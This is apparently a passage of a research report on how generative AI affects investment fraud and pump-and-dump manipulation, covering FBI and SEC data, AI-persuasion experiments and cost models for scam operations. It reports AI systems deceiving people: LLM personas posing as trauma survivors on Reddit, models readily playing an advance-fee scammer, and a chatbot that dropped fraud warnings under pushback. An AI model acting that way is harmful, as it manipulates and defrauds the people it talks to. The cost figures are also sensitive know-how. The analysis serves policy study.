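The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints with some link to AI, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List*. Investment complaints accounted for more than $632 million of those losses, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. The average loss per AI-linked complaint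 was about $40,000, nearly double the average for all complaints.

These figures mostly measure fraud against individuals, not price manipulation. In 2025, victims lost $7.2 billion to fake crypto platforms and $160 million to investment-club scams, the category that best matches ramp-and-dumps. Even if every investment-club scam had involved AI, more than $470 million of the AI-linked investment losses would have come from other schemes.

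AI-linked scams accounted for about 7% of the more than $8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams. The count of AI-linked cases could be too low, since the FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved. It says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The count could also be too high, since a victim might mention AI only because the scammer was selling an AI trading system.

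The FBI's complaint totals also leave out a lot of market manipulation. The government recovered $214 million from the China Liberal Education scheme alone, which is more than all the investment-club losses reported in 2025. Someone who bought a pumped stock after seeing its price rise may never learn that there was a scheme to report.

### AI as the bait

The SEC's suits against Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro in September 2026 show that a case can involve claims about AI even if nobody used it. Cryptoaiml allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors between August 2024 and March 2025. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the SEC's complaint, in which someone in a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community" posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. The group's organisers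 claimed that their trading signals were AI-generated and 98% accurate.

The SEC says no trading took place. When investors tried to withdraw money, the platform told them their accounts were locked and demanded more payments. TSAI Pro, which allegedly took more than $2.5 million, offered to rent out AI trading bots.

According to Claims Journal, participants in the Cryptoaiml chats who claimed to be fellow investors posted about their large gains and encouraged others to put money in. An LLM could have written those messages, but the SEC doesn't allege that one did. In both suits, AI was the product offered to investors. The same is true of the alleged $12.3 million fraud for which the SEC (2026) charged Nathan Fuller, a Texas man who said he would trade crypto with his own AI bots.

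### Why the lack of an American persona case proves little

No U.S. manipulation case made public so far appears to rest on personas that used an LLM to write their posts or chat messages. The Ostin case comes closest, but its reported AI content consists of fabricated videos and advertisements.

Generative AI's role in a market manipulation case could easily be missing from public records. Prosecutors have to show that a promoter lied, but not whether AI wrote the lie, so they may leave AI out. The Justice Department's announcement of the Ostin indictment doesn't mention AI, and a researcher who read only that document would have classified the case as ordinary impersonation.

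Cases also take years to appear. Sun published his articles in November 2023, and the decision against him came out in August 2026. If American cases take about as long, schemes that used the far better chatbots of 2026 may not become public until 2028 or 2029.

China may have a longer list of cases because its regulators catch and punish more of this activity, not because manipulators there use AI more. The regulators can fine someone for spreading a false market rumour even if that person never traded, as they did with Feng and Ban. They have also been looking for AI in particular. In March 2025, Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reported that the regulator planned to work with police and internet authorities against false market news, which AI was making easier to produce. The people they caught were also easy to find, since most posted from accounts that could easily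 be traced to them.

Some evidence points the other way. In June 2025, when capable chatbots were free, the accounts promoting CTRL Group were still posting identical comments. Whoever ran them either didn't think of using an LLM or saw no need for one.

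## Does AI-written persuasion work on investors?

In text conversations, LLMs change people's opinions more than most human persuaders do, and in a few experiments they have also persuaded people to part with small sums of money. It is much less clear whether they can persuade investors to buy a stock. No published experiment appears to have shown investors AI-written stock tips or fake testimonials and recorded what they bought, so the best available evidence comes from studies of politics, charity, shopping and pensions.

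An LLM would bring a promoter more sales only if it attracted buyers whom human advisers or copied comments like those about CTRL Group would have missed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. People in the main group then talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 LLMs instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. These conversations moved opinions by about nine points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

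The experiments also measured how much various features added to the effect:

| Feature | Average gain, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of a dozen or more draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
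| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal details about the reader | 0.4 |

The 200-word message, the closest thing in these experiments to a social-media post, still moved opinions by about seven points without any conversation.

The second model helped small LLMs more than commercial ones. It raised an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from about six points to about nine, matching a version of GPT-4o that had taken roughly fifty times as much computing power to train. Someone who wants a persuasive LLM therefore doesn't need to rent one from a company that might be watching for fraud.

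Personal details helped less than earlier work had suggested. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. The margin of error around the 81% was wide, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data on a far larger sample, none of which gained more than one point. Their result is probably the better guide for facts like age and politics, but it is less informative about the facts a fraudster would most like to have, such as a recent inheritance or a large loss the victim is desperate to win back.

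Facts and evidence mattered much more. Each checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points. This is only a correlation, but the instruction to use facts was randomly assigned, and it increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect.

The added claims were often wrong. About 81% of the LLMs' claims were accurate overall, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to use facts. In one test, they told an LLM to make things up, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. An obscure company offers its promoter few true facts, so an LLM writing twenty claims about it would probably have to invent more of them.

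### Chatbots against paid humans

Many early studies compared LLMs with people who had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders a bonus for succeeding. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz that paid money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for the right or the wrong answer.

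People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the right answer, it rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. A follow-up with another LLM, DeepSeek v3, included questions about finance. Deceptive arguments in the follow-up cut accuracy from 75% to 58% across all topics.

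Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mostly because quiz takers became more resistant to its arguments for wrong answers. Once they had confidently rejected one of those arguments, they followed Claude's advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. Human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way.

Victims of a ramp-and-dump may not get the same chance to notice that an adviser is unreliable, because their own purchases push up the price. The fake adviser's predictions therefore seem to come true until the organisers sell.

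For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger opponents, including four world champion debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Top performers could win up to £1,000. The topics were political, and the researchers again measured shifts on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
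| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, although the conversations had just as many turns.

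The two studies differ on why LLMs are more persuasive than humans. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" explained part of its advantage. In the debater study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and accounting for them didn't reduce its advantage. The number of claims explains that study's results better, but slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so their effects are hard to separate. Participants couldn't tell which claims were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes of opinion.

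These findings suggest that an AI posing as an investment adviser would lose most of its persuasive advantage if it texted like a human, but it wouldn't look human if it sent 300 words within a second. Even when texting like a human, it would be as persuasive as an elite debater, which is probably far better than a scam worker who copies from a script. It could also attach a long "research report" without arousing suspicion, since people expect those from investment advisers.

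The AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. But people need to stay convinced for only a few days or weeks for a pump-and-dump to work.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), study results range from LLMs clearly outperforming humans at persuasion to clearly underperforming them, and the context of each study explains much of the difference.

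### The Reddit test

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes it. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned these marks three to six times as often as human comments.

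The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that nobody had consented to it. The accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, posted false claims about traumatic experiences and, in some cases, tailored replies to guesses about people's personal characteristics. The researchers answered that they had checked every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the test impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

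The test is unusually relevant to astroturfing because the readers were unpaid and the personas pretended to be real people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign readers to human or AI comments. The human rate came from ordinary forum users, who may have put less effort into their replies or arrived later in the discussion. People also go to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their views, and few people open a stock forum for that reason.

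### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether LLMs could persuade people in conversation to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the first experiment, people the LLMs tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

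The versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Instructions to use facts were the best approach for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches in the second experiment. So how much an LLM changes opinions in surveys is a poor guide to how well it would sell anything.

The conversations mostly prompted action from people who already supported the cause. That may suit a stock promoter, who doesn't need to win over sceptics. Investors who treat pump-and-dumps as a lottery need only a reason to pick one stock over another.

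AI can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the debater study's experiments, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had raised money for that charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

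Donating part of a windfall is very different from risking savings on an unknown company. Shopping is a little closer to investing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. When an assistant only listed the sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one, which wasn't significantly more than with an ordinary search page. The results depended heavily on how, and how openly, the assistant promoted the products. But chatting with an assistant didn't significantly change how many people bought something at all, which was between 30% and 39% depending on the version.

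### Investment decisions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an investment pitch. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran experiments on finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in dollars or rupees, between a steady fund and a risky one. Then they either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with analysts' opinions. The chatbot and the cards both favoured the fund the researchers had picked in advance. Finally, participants divided the money again and could stake a small bonus, £1 in Britain, on their choice.

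More people moved towards the favoured fund after chatting with the AI than after reading the cards, and more of them staked the bonus. The AI's advantage over the cards was larger in finance than in health or public policy. But the AI did not significantly increase the number of people who asked to speak to a professional adviser.

The bonus is weak evidence that Gemini talked people into a bad decision. A £1 stake could become £2, stay at £1 or fall to 50 pence. If gains and losses were equally likely, staking the money was a good bet on average, so some people may have understood the offer better after asking questions about it. Participants also staked the money on their own final division between the funds, which may not have been the one Gemini promoted.

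The researchers told some versions of Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, and gave others only a hidden goal. The manipulative versions did more to strengthen people's existing views, but they didn't change more people's minds or get more of them to stake the bonus. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people that included purchasing decisions. An AI with a simple manipulative goal could sway people as much as one that used established psychological strategies. A fraudster may therefore not need special skill at prompting an LLM.

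Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments give a small hint about fake testimonials. Gemini struggled to outperform cards carrying invented customer reviews of food supplements, and the researchers suggest that people may have found reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions. The health experiments differed in other ways too, including Gemini's safety rules on health advice, so they are only weak evidence about fake investors posting about their profits.

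Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pensions. The employees divided an imaginary balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio, which they knew an AI had recommended. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final choices. Four in five people changed their portfolios, typically moving about halfway towards the advice.

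Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference. A table of recommended percentages led the employees to take on more risk, and a ramp-and-dump adviser's instructions are not much more elaborate. But the employees were choosing among ordinary pension products, and they might be more careful with a single unfamiliar stock and their own money.

Some evidence comes from real accounts, although it concerns honest advice. Choi and colleagues cite Bianchi and Brière (2026), who found that automated advice in employee savings plans led people to pay more attention to their investments and trade more.

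### A week of conversation

All of these experiments used brief contact, while a ramp-and-dump can involve weeks of chat. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied longer relationships by interviewing 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations. Since late 2024, all 34 people they had asked about AI reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam, and senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim sends money.

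The researchers then simulated the stage before that one. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a trained university employee and the other an LLM system that added typos, delayed its replies and started conversations. At the end, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the LLM and four for the human. The volunteers also trusted the LLM more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

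With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The LLM recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have had more use for one of them. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better. The experiment shows that an LLM can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but installing a free app is a much smaller step than wiring savings to a broker.

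### From an experiment to a market

Participants in nearly all of these experiments were paid, so they read what the LLM wrote. Someone scrolling through X or Reddit may look at a post for two seconds. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' debater study, the number of people who see a political message can matter more than how persuasive it is. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the effect of better writing in public posts.

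Private investment groups are more like the experiments because their members chose to be there. Getting people to join is the harder task. In the alleged Ostin scheme, fake celebrity videos drew people in, and none of these experiments tested videos.

The experiments also measure average effects, but a manipulator needs only a few buyers at the right moment. Suppose 100,000 people see a promotion and 0.1% of them buy the stock. If better writing raised that share to 0.15%, 50 more people would buy. If each spent about €7,000, the average stake Leuz and colleagues reported, they would spend €350,000, several times the value of CTRL Group shares traded on an ordinary day. Yet an experiment would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect the increase from 0.1% to 0.15%, more than the total number in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

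So even a small average effect on investors could be worth a lot to a promoter. But the same arithmetic helps explain why crude promotion works, as when stock spam found enough buyers to move prices. If clumsy messages already reach most of the people willing to gamble on an unknown stock, a better writer would find fewer new buyers.

The experiments provide even less evidence about astroturfing, because in almost all of them one chatbot talked to one person. Akbulut and colleagues note that their work doesn't cover the use of AI to produce content for influence campaigns. None of the studies showed participants a group of fake personas promoting the same stock. Such a group might be much more persuasive than a single chatbot, or readers might ignore it because they have learned to distrust enthusiastic strangers.

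### Chatbots that warn people

Potential victims can use LLMs too. According to a survey by the trading platform eToro, 19% of retail investors in 13 countries already use AI tools to choose or change their investments. An LLM that tends to agree with its users could encourage someone who is excited about a fraudulent investment.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested seven LLMs as advisers on twelve investment offers. Three offers were ordinary funds, three were legitimate but risky, and six were frauds or had implausible returns, such as 40% a year with no volatility. Some users asked for an honest assessment, while others were already enthusiastic. The users then pushed back against the LLM's warnings, for example by claiming to have done research or saying other people were investing. For comparison, 1,201 American adults played the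 adviser and faced the same offers and pressure.

None of the LLMs initially endorsed any of the six worst offers, while 13% to 14% of the human advisers did. The user's enthusiasm didn't weaken the LLMs' first warnings. After the user pushed back, 16% to 26% of the humans said they had dropped their warnings, depending on the type of offer, compared with 0% to 8% of the LLMs. An AI judge that read the humans' answers found fewer dropped warnings than the humans had reported. The LLMs switched to endorsing an offer in only 9 of 3,350 responses.

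Some LLMs maintained their warnings much better than others when users objected. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points after the user's first objection. In one case it dropped its warning entirely and gave the user a checklist for going ahead. Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger, but Gemini was less alert to offers with subtler problems. Instructions to keep users satisfied weakened the warnings, although the LLMs still gave them every time. A company that wants its trading app to be pleasant to use could therefore weaken its chatbot's warnings without meaning to.

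The LLMs were also too cautious about sound investments, endorsing the ordinary funds only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. People warned about an index fund may start to ignore other warnings.

A pump-and-dump would be a harder test than these offers. The stock trades on a real exchange and its price may have been rising for weeks, so a user could describe it to a chatbot without mentioning anything impossible. To recognize the scam, the chatbot would need to know about the private group, the instructions on when to buy and the promises of compensation for losses. A victim who trusts the adviser may leave those details out or never ask for a second opinion.

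## How does generative AI change a manipulator's costs and profits?

Generative AI removes most of the cost of talking to victims one at a time but does little to reduce a manipulator's other costs. Posts were already cheap to write, and the manipulator still has to buy the shares, open brokerage accounts, find victims and move the proceeds. The saving adds modestly to the profit from a large scheme, but it could make some small schemes worth attempting that otherwise would not be.

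An equation shows where each cost enters:

Profit = N × (S − B) − (C + A + D + M) − p × F

N is the number of shares, B the average buying price and S the average selling price. C is the cost of content, including chats with victims, A the cost of accounts, D the cost of distributing the message, and M the cost of moving the money. The chance of being caught is p, and F is the resulting loss from fines, seized money and prison time. In the earlier pump-and-dump example, a promoter bought a million shares at $0.50 and sold them at an average of $1.40, so the first term is $900,000.

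### Posts were already cheap

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the costs of propaganda campaigns, which need the same kind of short posts as astroturfing. From news reports about wages and quotas at Russian propaganda firms, he estimated that a human-written post costs $0.44 on average, with a plausible range of $0.06 to $1.91. An LLM could write one for about a cent. He expected most campaigns to have people check the LLM's drafts, and their labour would then make up most of the cost. In his model, an LLM saved money on average if at least a quarter of its drafts were usable, and a very reliable one cut writing costs by up to 70%.

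Musser's calculation used a price of $60 per million tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs read and write. OpenAI now charges $40 per million tokens written by GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and $0.50 per million written by its cheap GPT-6 Luna. Suppose a campaign needs 10,000 posts of 40 tokens, and the LLM reads 500 tokens of instructions before writing each one. The posts would cost about $56 with Astra and $0.70 with Luna. Human writers would cost $4,400 at Musser's average.

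But saving $4,400 adds only 0.5% to a $900,000 gain, which is why sceptics argue that text was never the bottleneck and AI changes little. Prices for fake engagement support this view. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is five cents per comment, including the account that posts it, so even a free LLM could save at most five cents per comment. LLM-written posts could still be more useful because they don't repeat each other, and copied text is one of the main signs of a coordinated campaign.

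AI companies can raise a manipulator's costs by banning abusive users, but probably not by much. In Musser's model, each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If only one LLM were available, detecting 10% of posts would be enough to make it not worth using. But if a propagandist can switch to a downloadable LLM that works 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents per post.

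### Conversations were not

Private chats take more labor than public posts, because a million people can read one copied post, while a chat reaches one person and needs a new reply every time that person writes. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in a romance-baiting operation in Myanmar. They found that 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by text and from scripts, while the other 13% handled everything else, including management and money laundering. A ramp-and-dump also needs weeks of similar friendly messages.

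*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured the cost of using AI for a much shorter fraud. Squire instructed ten LLMs to play a Facebook Marketplace seller who gives away patio furniture but wants a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. Eight of the ten played the seller in almost every conversation, without any trick to get around their safety rules, while Grok refused all 120 times. The same LLM also played the buyer, who paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. The conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

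Those buyers' behavior is weak evidence of how often people would pay, because they were instructed to want the furniture. One type of buyer also refused to pay a stranger without some sign of a real identity, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The most willing sellers overcame this by inventing names and phone numbers. The cost figure is more useful, since it depends mainly on prices and the length of the chat. But most payments came within three or four turns, and a ramp-and-dump lasts far longer.

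Suppose an LLM sends a victim 20 messages a day for 60 days. For each message, it reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages and writes 60 tokens. The table uses prices from OpenAI and from DeepInfra, which sells access to open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

| LLM | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per victim | Cost for 1,000 victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
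| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $51 | $51,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $13 | $13,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $1.90 | $1,900 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.64 | $640 |

Discounts for text the LLM has already read would lower these costs, and using an LLM that reasons at length before each reply would raise them.

Paid staff would cost much more. Scam workers manage dozens of chats at once, so 25 people could handle the same 1,000 victims at 40 each. At $3,000 a month per worker, including office costs, two months would cost $150,000, or $150 per victim.

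But many scam workers aren't paid staff. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than LLM access. If holding a captive worker costs a gang $300 a month, handling the 1,000 victims costs $15,000, less than with Astra but far more than with DeepSeek. The insiders' managers had forbidden Chinese LLMs, including some of the cheapest, for fear of government surveillance. So the reply to the sceptics, that conversation was the bottleneck, holds best for manipulators who pay wages.

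### The $900,000 scheme with cheaper chats

Suppose the promoter in the $900,000 example needs chats with 1,000 victims. The chats cost $150,000 with staff or $5,000 with an LLM. The $5,000 covers a cheap model, some software and a part-time supervisor. A second scheme needs the same number of chats, but its victims have less money and it gains only $100,000 from trading. All other costs are zero for now.

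| Scheme | Profit with staff | Profit with an LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $900,000 gain from trading | $750,000 | $895,000 |
| $100,000 gain from trading | −$50,000 | $95,000 |

The LLM raises the large scheme's profit by about 19%, but that scheme was already profitable. The small scheme goes from a loss to a profit, so AI's larger effect may be to increase the number of schemes people attempt.

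Generative AI could also change who the victims are. The small scheme earns $100 per victim, which doesn't cover a $150 conversation but does cover a $5 one. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers drop people with limited means early on because building trust takes so much time. If AI makes that work cost almost nothing, scammers have less reason to leave poorer people alone.

Savings on staff depend heavily on the assumed wages. If captive workers cost $15,000, the large scheme would have made $885,000 without the LLM, and the LLM adds just over 1% to that.

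An LLM that persuades better than staff might also raise the selling price. This would be worth as much as the saved wages if the average selling price rose from $1.40 to about $1.55. The experiments on AI persuasion didn't measure anything like an effect on selling prices.

### Finding victims still costs money

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people to talk to a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about five cents in LLM use, so a free LLM would have cut the total by just over 1%. In a second campaign, they offered people $1 to chat, which lowered the total to $2.64 per conversation. Even then, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement exchanged more than one message with the chatbot.

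Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. But this comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world while a video keeps only 1%, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

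Finding victims for investment fraud can cost far more than chatting with them. Qurium (2025), a digital-security organisation, examined leaked records from scam call centres that hired marketers to run fake celebrity advertisements. One network paid marketers at least $11 million in 12 months, and only 7% of the people who signed up became paying victims. Financial Mirror, a Cypriot newspaper, reports that one marketer received at least €1,000 for a single victim's details, about twenty times the cost of the most expensive chat in the table above. These call centres ran investment confidence scams, but ramp-and-dump organisers look for victims in the same places.

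If finding each victim costs $100, advertising costs each scheme $100,000. With an LLM, the large scheme still makes $795,000, but the small one loses $5,000. Cheap chats therefore make small schemes profitable only if reaching people is also cheap.

A new account run by an LLM doesn't have an audience that trusts it, so a manipulator can instead pay for someone else's. In September 2025, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT published a leaked price list for more than 200 crypto influencers, charging from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars per post, according to ForkLog (2025), a crypto news site. About 160 had accepted a promotion, and fewer than five of them labelled their posts as advertising. A person quoted by Vice said that crypto projects need people to "buy authenticity from", because customers want advice from influencers they already trust.

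### Accounts, capital and the way out

Social-media accounts are cheap for reasons unrelated to AI. Opening one usually requires a code that the platform sends to a phone number, and vendors sell access to these codes. In the year to July 2025, Cambridge researchers found an average price of $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The codes for a thousand X accounts, nearly as many as the fox8 network had, would cost about $100. Prices depend mostly on the country, averaging $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The codes don't always work. With one large vendor, the researchers could verify American Facebook accounts only 21% of the time. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

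Identity checks make brokerage accounts much harder to get. The FBI warns investors not to accept money for opening an account or sharing their details, since someone else could use the account for manipulation. An organiser who pays for accounts this way is buying other people's identities, which an LLM doesn't supply.

The manipulator also needs capital. The promoter in the example has to invest $500,000 and may have to leave it in an obscure stock for months. If the promotion fails, the promoter may be unable to sell the shares for close to the purchase price, and the money saved on chats is small compared with that risk.

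Fraudsters need intermediaries to get their money out. According to OCCRP's *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money*, an investigation by a network of journalists, the scam call centres used unlicensed "payment service providers". These providers used shell companies, proxy account holders and sham paperwork to move victims' money through major banks or convert it into cryptocurrency. A ramp-and-dump organiser can collect the proceeds more easily, by selling shares through a broker, but still has to hide who receives them.

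The expected penalty can outweigh all the savings from AI. The Chinese soda-ash trader Sun made about 85,000 yuan and had to pay 485,000 yuan, including the confiscated profit. Someone who expected the same gain and punishment would break even if the chance of being caught were about 18%. Eliminating the cost of writing the articles wouldn't change that figure much. AI could raise or lower the chance of being caught. A smaller staff means fewer witnesses, and varied posts are harder to match to one another, but an AI company may keep records of its customers' requests.

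### Forcing people to buy

A manipulator can also push up a share price without persuading anyone to buy. In September 2025, the SEC sued Dmitrii Kushnarev, a Russian national, over a scheme that allegedly ran from 2014 to 2021. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he bought thinly traded shares, and then he or unknown accomplices broke into other people's brokerage accounts and used their money to buy the same shares, pushing up the prices. The SEC believes the hackers exploited customers' own security problems, such as stolen passwords, rather than breaking into the brokers' systems.

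On April 27, 2016, a hacked account bought 46,200 shares of CYRX, a Nasdaq stock that normally traded 18,000 shares a day, for about $125,000 in seven minutes. The price had opened at $2.50 and reached $2.85. About an hour before the hacked account's purchases, four accounts that Kushnarev allegedly controlled had bought shares at $2.51 to $2.60. They sold at $2.74 to $2.80 for a total of $78,700, of which only about $7,000 was profit.

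The whole scheme allegedly brought in about $31 million in gross proceeds but only $1.5 million in net profit, or about five cents per dollar of sales. Most of the proceeds only covered what he had spent on the shares. Forced buying in options was far more profitable per dollar of sales. From 2019, he allegedly bought options that hardly anyone traded, then used hacked accounts to buy them from him at inflated prices. In one sale in May 2021, he received $15,600, of which $12,680 was profit.

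The hackers replaced the cost of content and distribution in the equation with the cost of stolen passwords. Kushnarev still needed capital, accounts and a way to move money. The SEC (2025) says he used more than 20 fake identities to open over 100 bank and brokerage accounts, often with images of false passports. Most of that happened before good AI image generators existed, so determined forgers evidently didn't need them, but the generators may now help less skilled ones.

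Other cases follow the same pattern. The SEC accused Igors Nagaicevs of hijacking accounts at least 159 times in 2009 and 2010 and making more than $850,000, according to Courthouse News. Brokers reimbursed customers for more than $2 million in losses. A 2022 case involved hacked accounts, two microcap stocks and about $1.3 million in proceeds, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

Hacking brokerage accounts and persuading their owners to buy are substitutes, so a manipulator can choose whichever is cheaper. A hacked customer usually notices and complains, and the broker may have to pay, so brokers have a strong reason to improve their security. A persuaded customer places the order personally and may not complain for weeks. If logins become harder to steal while AI-run chats become cheaper, some manipulators will probably switch to persuasion. That would increase the number of AI-run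 pumps without necessarily increasing manipulation overall.

### When everyone can afford a crowd

The calculations so far assume that one manipulator gets cheaper chats and nothing else changes, but rivals can use the same LLMs. If every organiser saves $145 per victim, each can afford to pay up to $145 more to find the next one. Marketers and platforms that sell advertising by auction could capture much of the saving.

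More schemes would also compete for the same buyers. Only some investors will buy an unknown stock on a stranger's advice, and they can spend their savings only once. With twice as many schemes and the same pool of money, each promoter would find fewer buyers near the peak price and have to sell at a lower average price.

Economic theory gives no simple answer about how competition among manipulators ends. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who use AI to influence public opinion. In the model, cheaper persuasion makes society polarise faster, but rivalry between two elites can strengthen or weaken that effect, depending partly on how much persuasion costs. The model isn't about markets, but it is a good reason not to estimate manipulators' total profits by multiplying one manipulator's gain by the number of people with access to a chatbot.

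Readers can adapt too. Suppose 80 of every 100 enthusiastic posts about small stocks are honest and the stocks they praise gain 10% on average, while the other 20 are fake and their stocks lose 20%. A reader who can't tell them apart and follows them all gains 4% on average. If cheap LLMs raise the number of fakes from 20 to 80, the same reader loses 5% and should ignore all the posts, including the 80 honest ones.

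An investor with a real insight about a small company then struggles to get anyone's attention, and the company may find it harder to attract shareholders. Something like this has already happened on a small scale without AI. After the SEC exposed paid articles on investment websites, investors also traded less on honest articles.

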